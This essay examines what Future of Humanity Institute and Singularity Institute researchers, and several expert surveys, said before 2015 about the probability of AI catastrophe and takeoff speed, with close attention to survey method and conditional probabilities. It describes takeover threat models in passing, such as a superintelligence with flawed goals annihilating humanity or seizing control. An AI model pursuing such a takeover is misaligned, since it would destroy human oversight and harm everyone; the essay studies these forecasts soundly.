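# What Oxford and Singularity Institute researchers said before 2015 about the probability of AI catastrophe and the speed of takeoff

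## The two institutes and how to compare their statements

Before 2015, two small organisations produced most of the writing on artificial intelligence (AI) as a threat to human survival. One was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The other was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a California nonprofit that grew up around the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Both groups thought machines might one day far exceed human intelligence and that this could end very badly, but their reputations differ. Oxford publications gave modest probabilities or carefully hedged sentences. Yudkowsky and the people around him wrote as though disaster were close to certain unless somebody first worked out how to give an AI safe goals.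 They also wrote as though an AI would go from human level to far beyond it very quickly.

It is harder to tell whether the two groups actually believed different things, because they wrote for different readers and under different pressures, and often made estimates about different events.

### California and Oxford

The Singularity Institute is the older of the two. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded it on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy reports that its stated purpose was to prepare people for the day when machines become more intelligent than they are. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later served as the institute's director of research, knew Yudkowsky in those years. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) recalls that Yudkowsky was more excited than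 frightened and hoped to solve the safety problem himself before anyone else built a dangerous machine. Yudkowsky became more pessimistic later, as he came to see how hard the problem was, so the year of a Yudkowsky quotation matters a good deal.

The institute ran on very little money. A prospective donor reviewed its tax filings in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). The institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants in its early years. In 2007, three people gave a total of $323,000, including $125,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Holden Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the staff and noted expenses of about $500,000 a year. Income over the previous year had been $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel.

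Michael Vassar was president of the Singularity Institute by June 2010, when GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) appeared. Karnofsky's notes describe Yudkowsky as turning many online essays into books, while researchers Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman tried to get the group's ideas into academic venues. Luke Muehlhauser ran the institute after Vassar.

The institute stated most of its views outside journals, on mailing lists such as SL4 (begun in 2000), on blogs, in technical reports, at its annual public conference, the Singularity Summit (from 2006), and on the discussion site LessWrong (from 2009). That changed near the end of the period. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser counted more than thirty research papers and announced a shift of funds towards research. Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the Summit that same month,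 and the institute agreed to change its name to prevent confusion between the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January.

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years, with money from the technology author James Martin. Anders Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers, wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), after Oxford let it close in April 2024. He describes a group of three salaried researchers and a director who felt strong pressure to produce papers that other academics would recognise as academic. They sometimes took on less relevant topics to bring in money. The first large project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Members had talked about AI risk for years, Sandberg writes, but it became a core part of their academic research only around 2010, after Bostrom had begun a book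 on threats to human survival and the AI chapter had grown too long. That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and by September 2013 it had a budget of $1.1 million and the equivalent of twelve full-time staff.

Kaj Sotala's *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (2011) directly compared the two institutes to see which made better use of donations. FHI's own report highlighted 22 journal articles and listed 34 book chapters and 95 lectures and conference presentations. The Singularity Institute had 15 papers, with one citation between them, and Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, which ran to about a million words. The difference in resources was much smaller. One reader estimated FHI's at roughly $711,000 for the year to autumn 2009, while the Singularity Institute had $628,000 in 2009.

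These figures overstate Oxford's value as a source on AI, however, because 39 of the 59 citations to FHI's highlighted articles went to one paper on cognitive enhancement. There are few Oxford texts on AI catastrophe from before 2011, and a handful of hedged sentences have come to be treated as the opinion of the whole institute.

In a comment that Sotala quoted under the post, Bostrom said that a shortage of unrestricted money forced FHI to "chase academic funding pots" and so to do some less relevant work. With unrestricted money, he added, the research FHI would choose probably matched what "a person with SIAI-typical estimates would prefer". This suggests that Bostrom saw the Singularity Institute as having distinctive estimates, but thought the difference had little bearing on what to study next. We can't infer from the comment how far his own estimates were from theirs, since a person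 who puts the risk at 10% and a person who puts it at 90% may well want the same research done.

### People and projects in common

The two groups sometimes worked together. Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky also spoke at a conference on the same theme that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) held on 17–20 July 2008. FHI conducted an informal survey of risks at the conference, and that survey is the source of the best-known "Oxford" number. A report on the survey is on FHI's *Global Catastrophic Risks* website.

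FHI also started the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and LessWrong grew out of it. Both institutes claimed credit for LessWrong, although Sotala counted it as Yudkowsky's creation. Overcoming Bias later became the personal blog of Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and an unpaid research associate at FHI. In late 2008, Hanson argued at length against Yudkowsky's picture of a very fast takeoff. He argued from economics and spoke only for himself. FHI did not employ him, so the debate was not one between Oxford and the Singularity Institute.

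Shulman is even harder to assign to one institute. In early 2011 he was working for the Singularity Institute; by September 2013 he was a research associate at FHI, and he wrote a paper with Armstrong and Bostrom on races between AI developers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky co-wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI. Goertzel argued that nearly all the core ideas of *Superintelligence* had appeared earlier or at the same time in Yudkowsky's writing, and that Bostrom differed mainly in his far more sober and academic tone. Goertzel had worked with both men and criticized both, so he was well informed but hardly neutral. Even if he is right about the ideas, Bostrom and Yudkowsky could share an argument and still disagree about how likely its conclusion was.

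### Existential catastrophe, Friendly AI and takeoff

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. It could therefore include a future in which humans lived on with no prospect of regaining control of their affairs. A war that killed billions would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt. Shulman argued in GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013) that an AI catastrophe is unusually likely to be existential, because a hostile AI would grow more capable with time, whereas the effects of a nuclear winter fade and allow recovery.

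Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose goals are reliably good for humans and stay so as it improves itself. The capital letter marks a technical term, which even close colleagues could misread. In a November 2008 exchange, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Hanson used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate all the others. Yudkowsky objected that the word referred to what a mind ultimately wants and how it finally behaves. A mind more powerful than every rival could be Friendly, he said, as long as it did not kill people or tell them what to do. In this usage, predicting that one AI will dominate the world does not amount to predicting catastrophe.

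Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast or hard takeoff (informally, "foom") happens too quickly for people to respond. Bostrom reserves "fast" for minutes to days, but other authors draw the line elsewhere. For example, Goertzel reads Bostrom as expecting the passage to take years rather than decades, which may sound fast to someone who had imagined half a century but isn't fast by Bostrom's definition. The speed of a takeoff also doesn't determine its date. Someone could consistently expect human-level AI no earlier than 2150 and expect it to surpass us within hours.

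### What to ask of each number

Comparing two statements about AI catastrophe requires knowing five things about each: whose belief it is, what event it concerns, by what date the event would happen, what condition the belief assumes, and whether it is the person's own impression or has been adjusted for what other people think.

Estimates are often easy to attribute to the wrong people. A survey median, for example, summarizes the respondents' views, not those of the institute that ran the survey. Published views are also a biased sample, because, as Shulman pointed out to GiveWell, people who believe the risks are larger are more likely to write about them.

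The notes of the same conversation also show why it matters which event a statement describes. They record that Shulman expected "Earth-derived civilization" to exist in a million years, and also that AI seemed to pose a larger existential risk than nuclear war or the other catastrophes under discussion. The first statement is not necessarily optimistic about AI, because a civilization of machines that had replaced humanity would, on a literal reading, also be Earth-derived.

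The period a probability covers can change the number more than people expect. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction every year. The same assumption gives a chance of about 9.5% over a century (1 − 0.999^100) and about 63% over a thousand years.

Leaving out the condition causes the most confusion. An unconditional probability is the probability of an event by a stated date with nothing else assumed, while a conditional probability takes something else as given. To use invented numbers, one person might put the chance of existential catastrophe through AI at 5% by 2100, and another might put it at 95% if superintelligent AI is built without a solution to the Friendly AI problem. One person can hold both beliefs, despite the large difference between the numbers. The unconditional probability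 is the product of three probabilities: that anyone builds such an AI by 2100, that the builders lack a solution if they do, and that catastrophe follows in that case (the 95%). For simplicity, this calculation assumes that catastrophe would follow before 2100 and that an AI built with a solution never causes one.

| Invented person | Superintelligent AI by 2100 | No solution, if built | Catastrophe, if built without a solution | Catastrophe through AI by 2100 |
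|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 20% | 95% | about 5% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 95% | about 5% |
| C | 80% | 90% | 95% | about 68% |

A and B both hold the seemingly incompatible pair of views, A because of trust that researchers will solve the problem in time, and B because of doubt that the machine will arrive this century. C agrees with them about what an AI without a solution would do but is more than ten times as worried. If A quoted the last column in a journal and C quoted the column before it in a blog post, a reader would see 5% against 95% and attribute the whole gap to a disagreement about the danger of unsafe AI, even though that is the only matter on which they agree.

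Goertzel summarises Bostrom as holding that superintelligence is very likely to lead to terrible outcomes, such as the extermination of all humans, unless its makers meet extremely particular conditions. If that summary is fair, Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher with a reputation for caution, held a conditional view close to the one that made Yudkowsky sound extreme. But Goertzel's summary is a reviewer's paraphrase, and we would need Bostrom's own sentences to establish that he held this view.

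A statement can report either an independent impression or an all-things-considered belief. An independent impression is what a person would believe from their own reasoning alone. An all-things-considered belief also takes into account other people's disagreement and the person's own possible biases. Karnofsky kept the two apart when talking to the Singularity Institute in 2011. His intuition was that its work would not help to bring about Friendly AI, but he gave that intuition little weight because he knew so little about the field. He looked instead at the people who should know more about it, most of whom seemed to ignore the institute's arguments or disagree with them. His intuition and their apparent views both gave him reason to doubt the institute's work, but a person's independent impression and all-things-considered belief can differ.

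Suppose two researchers each conclude from their own reasoning that the chance of catastrophe is 50%. One notices that most AI experts think the idea far-fetched, and lowers the estimate to 10%. The other thinks those experts have never examined the argument, and lowers it only to 45%. If both publish their final numbers without saying that they adjusted them for expert opinion, readers will look for a disagreement about AI, when the two differ only over how far to trust the experts.

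## The 2008 Oxford survey and the polls that followed

The best-known "Oxford" number, a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction before 2100, comes from an informal survey at FHI's July 2008 conference. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked participants for their best guess at the chance that, before 2100, each of eight kinds of disaster would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or cause human extinction. Participants also guessed the overall chance that humanity would die out by then.

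### The 2008 answers

The table gives the median answers, meaning the middle ones when all answers are ranked by size. The last column, which is not in the original, divides the median for extinction by the median for a billion deaths.

| Disaster before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Extinction as a share of the billion-dead figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
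| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
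| Overall risk of extinction | – | – | 19% | – |

AI tied for the highest extinction estimate with weapons made by molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building products atom by atom. It ranked well below the top for smaller disasters. Respondents thought a natural pandemic was six times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but that AI was a hundred times as likely to kill everyone.

AI was also the only disaster for which respondents gave the same median probability to a billion deaths and to extinction. A nuclear war could kill a billion people and leave several billion alive, and the median for a billion deaths from nuclear war was ten times the median for extinction. Respondents seem to have thought that an AI able and inclined to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone else. They also allowed for smaller AI disasters, since their median for a million deaths was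 twice as high as for a billion.

In Reason's *The End of Humanity*, the journalist Ronald Bailey reports that Yudkowsky told conference participants an unfriendly AI would kill off humanity, with no final battle and nowhere to hide. Yudkowsky also said people would get only one chance to build a friendly one.

The typical respondent probably did expect that an AI disaster big enough to kill a billion people would kill everyone, but the equal medians don't prove that most respondents thought so. Suppose five people put the chance of a billion deaths at 40%, 20%, 5%, 4% and 2%, and the same five, in the same order, put the chance of extinction at 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% and 0%. Both medians are 5%, but only the third person thinks a disaster that kills a billion people would kill everyone. The other four think humanity would have at least an even chance of surviving it.

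### What the 5% leaves out

The question covered only extinction, so a respondent who feared a permanent machine takeover that left some humans alive could still have given a low probability.

Sandberg and Bostrom also didn't ask how likely superintelligent AI was to exist by 2100, so we can't work out from the unconditional 5% how dangerous the respondents thought such an AI would be. A respondent could reach 5% by thinking that superintelligent AI had a 50% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it did, or a 6% chance of arriving and a more than 80% chance of causing extinction.

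A median arrival date from some other poll can't fill the gap, because medians don't combine in this way. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, warn that multiplying a group's median for the arrival of superintelligence by its median for extinction in that event can give a very different result from the group's median for extinction through AI. In an invented example, three people put the chance of arrival at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance of extinction if it arrives at 90%, 50% and 10%. Their overall estimates are 9%, 25% and 9%, so the median is 9%, but multiplying the two medians gives 25%.

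### The authors' caveats

Sandberg and Bostrom recommended taking the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out non-responses, though some people may have left a box blank to mean zero. The omission matters more for AI than for war or influenza, because a person who thought superintelligent AI impossible had an obvious reason to skip the question. Counting those blanks as zeros would have lowered the median or left it unchanged.

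They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to give an event a higher total probability when it is split into named parts. Its usual sign is that the parts add up to more than the whole. Here the eight extinction medians add up to about 17.6%, even with nuclear war counted twice because "all wars" includes it, which is less than the overall median of 19%. This doesn't rule out the bias, because medians need not add up, and respondents who had just considered eight ways for humanity to die may have raised their overall estimate too.

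They also worried about the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because examples of it come easily to mind, and they mentioned optimism and pessimism too. Sandberg criticized the whole method more bluntly in *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), a blog post from four days after the conference. He wrote that asking people to estimate likelihoods invites cognitive biases and politics, and leads people to confuse how probable a thing is with how much it concerns them. He also noted that nearly all the disagreements at the conference had been about probability of some kind.

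### Who was in the room

Sandberg and Bostrom do not state how many people answered, and the conference programme gives no attendance figure. James Hughes, a bioethicist who contributed to the new *Global Catastrophic Risks* volume and spoke at the conference, wrote in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008) that the organisers wanted to bring together some of the volume's contributors.

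The programme of the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference (2008) lists 21 talks, on subjects including comets, cosmic explosions, the 1918 influenza, particle physics, insurance, nuclear terrorism and climate change. Only one talk had AI as its main example, and Yudkowsky gave it on the last morning. In his abstract, published in the conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), he argues that people may overlook intelligence as a force for good or harm because it is so hard to analyse.

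Few of the speakers were specialists in AI. Most of them knew a great deal about some other catastrophe, and if the rest of the audience was like them, the 5% is largely the opinion of such people. They may have given too little weight to a danger outside their own fields. But people who spend four days at a conference on the end of the world are more likely than most to think it could happen. The first bias would have lowered the estimate and the second would have raised it, and the survey doesn't show which was stronger.

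The conference talks may also have influenced the respondents. Bailey reports that the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism acknowledged that neither could cause human extinction, while other speakers described self-improving AI and nanotechnology as dangers that could. A talk on molecular manufacturing directly followed Yudkowsky's. The medians follow the same pattern, with 5% for AI and for nanotech weapons and 1% or less for nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. Sandberg and Bostrom do not record when people filled in the form, so it is unclear how much the talks affected the answers. Beard and colleagues point out that averaging many opinions improves accuracy only if people judge independently, which is hard to ensure at a conference.

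The respondents also disagreed when asked for advice to policymakers. Some proposed not funding technologies such as AI and nanotechnology at all. Others wanted crash programmes, so that the right people would develop these technologies first and understand the risks.

### How a conference poll became Oxford's number

The 5% is the median guess of the conference participants who answered the question, not an estimate by FHI, Bostrom or Sandberg. The cover of the technical report carries a notice that the authors' views do not necessarily reflect those of the institute. Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's leading theorist, and Robin Hanson both spoke at the conference and could have filled in the form, so the "Oxford" figure may well include Yudkowsky's answer.

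Even so, people cite the results as FHI's. A forum post, *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 10%, or 5–19%, and names three sources. These are "FHI's casual 2008 survey", which gave 19%; a 2018 Vox article that cites the same survey; and the Stern Review, which assumed 0.1% a year for an economic model. The apparent agreement between sources therefore comes from one informal poll, counted twice, and a modelling assumption. Beard and colleagues found that researchers in the field often keep repeating weak estimates although better ones exist.

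FHI's own members made different guesses. The Future of Life Institute's *FHI*, a later profile of the group, describes a whiteboard in the Oxford office on which members had marked their personal estimates of the chance that humanity would die out within a hundred years. Some were optimistic, and the most pessimistic were as high as 40%. The profile separates these from the conference participants' estimate of 19%. The whiteboard covered extinction from any cause, so it doesn't show what anyone at FHI thought about AI in particular. But it does show that FHI had no single institutional estimate, and that at least one member's estimate was about twice the typical conference participant's.

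### The 2011 conference poll

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) ran another survey, this time entirely about AI, at its Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford on 14–17 January 2011. It describes the conference as a meeting of experts and students from philosophy, cognitive science and machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 responses, a response rate of about 41%. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy.

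The form defined human-level machine intelligence as one that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Assuming no global catastrophe halted progress, the median respondent gave it a 10% chance of existing by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. Two of the 35 respondents thought it was impossible.

Respondents then divided their probability among five kinds of "ultimate consequences", from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". Unlike the 2008 question, this one had no deadline and covered more than extinction. It also asked what would follow if such a machine were created, so the answers don't reflect doubts about whether one will be. Sandberg and Bostrom published the answers as a chart, without exact shares. They report that the two extremes received more weight than the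 middle, and that many individuals gave high probabilities to both, so the pattern did not come from disagreement between optimists and pessimists. People who expected human-level AI later were more likely to expect neutral results.

Because of this pattern, any single number about AI risk can be misleading. Someone who puts 30% on catastrophe and 50% on a wonderful future can sound like a pessimist or an enthusiast, depending on which number is quoted.

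Sandberg and Bostrom said the results should be taken with "a large grain of salt" because the sample was small and some participants had come in groups and presumably shared opinions. Sandberg, blogging as Anders3 (2011), added in *When will we get our robot overlords?* that a small study of a self-selected group proves nothing in particular. He found the dates similar to those from earlier polls, but thought that people who answer such polls tend to share a mental model.

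### The Müller–Bostrom survey

In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher with posts at FHI and Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, made a more serious attempt to find out what experts believed. They sent an online questionnaire to four groups and received 170 responses from 549 invitations, or 31%. A few people belonged to more than one group, and their answers counted once in each. A short version of the results appeared in 2014, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) gives them in full.

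Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They avoided terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", which might have put some respondents off. The median respondent gave such a machine a 50% chance of existing by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, assuming that science continued without major disruption. These dates exclude anyone who ticked "never", as 16.5% did when asked for the 90% date.

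Respondents assumed that such a machine would exist at some point and judged its overall impact on humanity in the long run. They divided 100% among five options, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". In the table, "bad or worse" is the combined share for that option and "on balance bad".

| Group | Responses | Extremely bad (mean) | Bad or worse (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
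| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 18% | 35% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 24% | 36% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 6% | 19% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 8% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 18% | 31% |

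The overall 18% depends heavily on who replied. About two thirds of the responses came from people who had attended conferences organised by Müller or FHI, and the authors note that these people knew whom they were answering. The Greek researchers and the most cited authors together gave existential catastrophe a probability of only about 7%. Participants in the artificial general intelligence conferences, who believe that the field should aim directly at human-level machines, gave a probability more than three times as high.

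The difference between this 18% and the 5% of 2008 doesn't show that experts had become more worried, because the question had changed and the 18% is a mean, while the 5% is a median. A few very pessimistic respondents can raise a mean a lot but hardly move a median. If nine people answer 5% and one answers 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%.

Even the more sceptical groups did not dismiss the danger. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) replied to a critic who had claimed that few real experts saw a threat. They looked at the most cited authors separately and found that more than half of those who responded had put at least a 15% chance on a bad or extremely bad outcome. They also quote Bostrom as disagreeing with his respondents' median dates, which he thought left too little probability for a late arrival.

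People who find the subject silly are less likely to answer a questionnaire about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused because he thought even asking such questions was biased and a waste of time. To test whether non-response had skewed the results, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by personal email. Three then answered. Their dates did not suggest that the majority who had not replied expected machine intelligence to arrive later, but three people are too few to settle the matter. The comparison also covered only dates, so it does not show whether those who never replied thought catastrophe less likely.

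Earlier polls show how much the choice of respondents can matter. Müller and Bostrom obtained unpublished results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 123 people predicted when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% chose more than fifty years and 41% chose never. Müller and Bostrom also mention a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie described in 1973. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

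Later surveys have reached many more researchers. AI Impacts received 2,778 responses in October 2023, a 15% response rate, and Gizmodo reported the result as a 5% chance that uncontrollable AI wipes out humanity. Nobody seems to have repeated the question in a comparable poll in 2025 or 2026.

### From human level to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom asked about the speed of takeoff, which neither of the two earlier FHI polls had covered. Respondents again assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. They then gave the probability that machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow within two years, and within thirty years.

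| Group | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 60% |
| Artificial general intelligence | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 5% | 55% |
| Most cited authors | 5% | 50% |
| All | 10% | 75% |

Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts give a low probability to a fast takeoff but a significant one to superintelligence within thirty years. In their abstract they make the stronger claim that experts expect the step to superintelligence to take less than thirty years. That claim fits the participants in the artificial general intelligence conferences, who put the probability at 90%, much better than the most cited authors, who put it at 50%.

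Two years is also much longer than Bostrom's fast takeoff, which he defines as lasting minutes to days. Any takeoff that fast would also happen within two years, so if respondents were consistent, their median probability for it could not have been above the 10% they gave for two years, and it was probably lower. The question also used a weaker standard for superintelligence. It required machines to greatly exceed humans only in most professions, whereas Müller and Bostrom's definition elsewhere in the paper requires this in virtually all domains of interest.

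Opinions varied widely around these medians. The mean probability given to a takeoff within two years was 19%, almost double the median, because some respondents thought it far more likely than the typical expert did. The survey shows that a minority took a rapid takeoff seriously, but not that experts in general expected one within hours or days. That minority was probably larger among attendees of the artificial general intelligence conferences, whose median was three times that of the most cited authors.

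## Bostrom's own statements, from 2002 to "Superintelligence"

The Oxford surveys recorded the opinions of conference-goers and AI researchers, so for Bostrom's own opinion we have to look at his writing. Between 2002 and 2013 he stated or quoted several probabilities of catastrophe, but always for all existential risks combined. In "Superintelligence", his 2014 book on AI, he gave no probability of his own for catastrophe.

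### The 25% floor of 2002

Bostrom gave the earliest estimate in *Existential Risks* (2002), when he was at Yale and FHI did not yet exist. He wrote that in his subjective opinion it would be misguided to set the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. The people he thanked for comments included Hanson and Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, so the paper can hardly be treated as an Oxford view separate from the Singularity Institute's.

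The belief is Bostrom's own and assumes no condition, but it has no deadline. It gives only a minimum probability, so someone who thought disaster 90% likely could have agreed with it. Bostrom had reviewed the research on how people misjudge risks and found it ambiguous, and he accepted that responsible thinkers could arrive at a fairly broad range of numbers. But he didn't mention moving his own number towards theirs, so his number is probably closer to an independent impression than to an all-things-considered belief.

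The event is much broader than extinction. Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four groups:

- **Bangs:** a sudden disaster wipes out all intelligent life that came from Earth.
- **Crunches:** humans survive but never develop into "posthumanity", his word for a far more capable successor.
- **Shrieks:** some form of posthumanity arises, but it achieves only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable.
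- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilization gradually loses the things we value.

The 25% covers all four, so it includes a world government that permanently halts technology and the possibility that the necessary technology is too difficult to develop. It also includes the chance that we are living in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off.

Bostrom listed eleven bangs in rough order of how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the end of the simulation, and ahead of an engineered disease. He offered the order as a basis for discussion, not a firm assertion. In his AI scenario, people mistakenly give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate humankind, assuming its intellectual advantage gives it enough power to do so. For example, they ask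 it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

The ranking puts a loose upper limit on the probability of the AI scenario. If only one of the bangs can happen, and three are at least as likely as the AI one, then AI can account for no more than a quarter of the total risk. If the total is 25%, the limit is 6.25%, not far from the 5% median in the 2008 survey. If the total is 60%, the limit is 15%. The ranking sets no lower limit, since the top three could account for nearly all of the risk.

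But "flawed superintelligence" also appears among the paper's shrieks, as a machine that takes over and carries out its faulty goals. Another shriek has a few people controlling the first superintelligence and using it to impose their own values on the world. Bostrom thought the shrieks had "substantial probability". Adding up all the ways AI goes wrong in the paper would give a higher probability than fourth place suggests, though we can't tell how much higher.

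Bostrom nonetheless wanted superintelligence to arrive early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that an early superintelligence could help with other dangers, for instance by advising on policy and speeding up the development of defences against nanotechnology weapons. This argument works only if waiting would not make superintelligence itself much safer.

### From 2003 to 2013

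A year later, Bostrom was in Oxford's philosophy faculty and writing about AI alone. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) called superintelligence the most important invention people would ever make. He expected it to bring explosive progress in every field of science and technology, because it would do research with superhuman efficiency. He was describing what would happen if somebody built one, and he attached no probability to disaster. He also raised the possibility, hedged with "may" and "perhaps", that takeoff would last days rather than years. He wrote this two years before FHI opened.

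In *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?*, a January 2006 article for the World Economic Forum's annual magazine, Bostrom (2006) repeated that a figure below 25% would be misguided, again without giving a deadline. He also cited other people's estimates. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction over the next five hundred years above 30%, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave our present civilization no better than even odds of surviving the century. The article mentioned AI only in one question, about what would happen if we built computers that were smarter than humans and could improve themselves.

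Two months later a blog post, *Doom soon?* (2006), said that Bostrom saw about a 50% chance of human extinction this century. Bostrom did not give that estimate in the article. The blogger seems to have taken Rees's odds, changed the event from the end of our civilization to human extinction, and attributed the result to Bostrom.

Bostrom also changed the claim. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he wrote that his 2002 paper had maintained that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster "in this century" below 25%. The 2002 paper sets no such time limit. The closest it comes is a separate comment on which risks are greatest over a couple of centuries or less.

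The deadline in the 2009 version makes the claim much stronger. If the risk is 25% over three centuries and the same in each, the risk in any one century is only about 9%, so someone could accept the 2002 version and reject the 2009 one. Bostrom may have become more worried, or he may already have had this century in mind in 2002.

The 2009 chapter is also firmer about takeoff. Bostrom wrote that once AI matches the human mind in general reasoning, superintelligence is "likely to follow swiftly" from better software and hardware. "Likely" is stronger than the "may" of 2003, but "swiftly" could mean days or years. He cited Yudkowsky to support the claim that superintelligent machines could determine whether humanity has a future. He also warned that publication bias might explain alarming estimates like his own, and Shulman made the same point to GiveWell in 2013.

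In a 2013 article arguing that preventing existential risk should be a global priority, Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10–20% for the total risk this century were "fairly typical" among people who had examined the issue. He was reporting what others thought, so this doesn't show that he had lowered his own estimate of at least 25%, and he added that the most reasonable estimate might be substantially higher or lower. The low end of the range is close to the 9.5% per century that follows from the Stern Review's assumption, and the high end is close to the 19% from FHI's 2008 conference survey, so the "typical" view may rest partly on FHI's own poll.

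The table sets out the numbers that Bostrom gave or quoted. None is for AI alone, and none depends on a stated condition.

| Where | Probability | Whose belief | Event | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | At least 25% | Bostrom | Any existential disaster | No date |
| Bostrom, 2006 | At least 25% | Bostrom | Any existential disaster | No date |
| Bostrom, 2006 | Above 30% | Leslie | Human extinction | Within 500 years |
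| Bostrom, 2006 | At least 50% | Rees | End of present civilization | This century |
| Bostrom, 2009 | At least 25% | Bostrom | Any existential disaster | This century |
| Bostrom's article, 2013 | 10–20% | People who had examined the issue | Any existential disaster | This century |

### Bostrom's differences with the experts

*Superintelligence* opens with a short history of AI, followed by the results of the survey Bostrom ran with Müller. The few sentences where Bostrom says how his opinion differs from the respondents' are the closest the book comes to a personal forecast.

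Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the survey respondents did. Their medians left only a 10% chance that it would not exist by 2075, and he thought 10% was too low even for 2100.

But he gave a higher probability than they did to superintelligence coming relatively soon after human-level AI, without saying how much higher or what he meant by soon. In the same chapter, he compared AI progress to a train that will probably not stop at "Humanville Station" but "swoosh right by".

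He also had a more polarized view of the consequences than the respondents did. He thought that an extremely good or an extremely bad outcome was "somewhat more likely than a more balanced outcome", which seems to mean that he gave the two extremes a combined probability of slightly more than 50%. The respondents' average was 42%, made up of 24% for extremely good and 18% for extremely bad.

Bostrom doesn't say how he would divide his total between a wonderful future and catastrophe. His sentence is consistent with 50% for the first and 5% for the second, or the reverse. It also assumes that human-level AI exists, and it has no deadline.

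### How fast a takeoff would be

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by their length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The length determines what people could do in response. During a takeoff lasting several decades, governments could negotiate treaties and researchers could test safety methods on real systems, but if it lasted an afternoon, people could rely only on what they had prepared beforehand.

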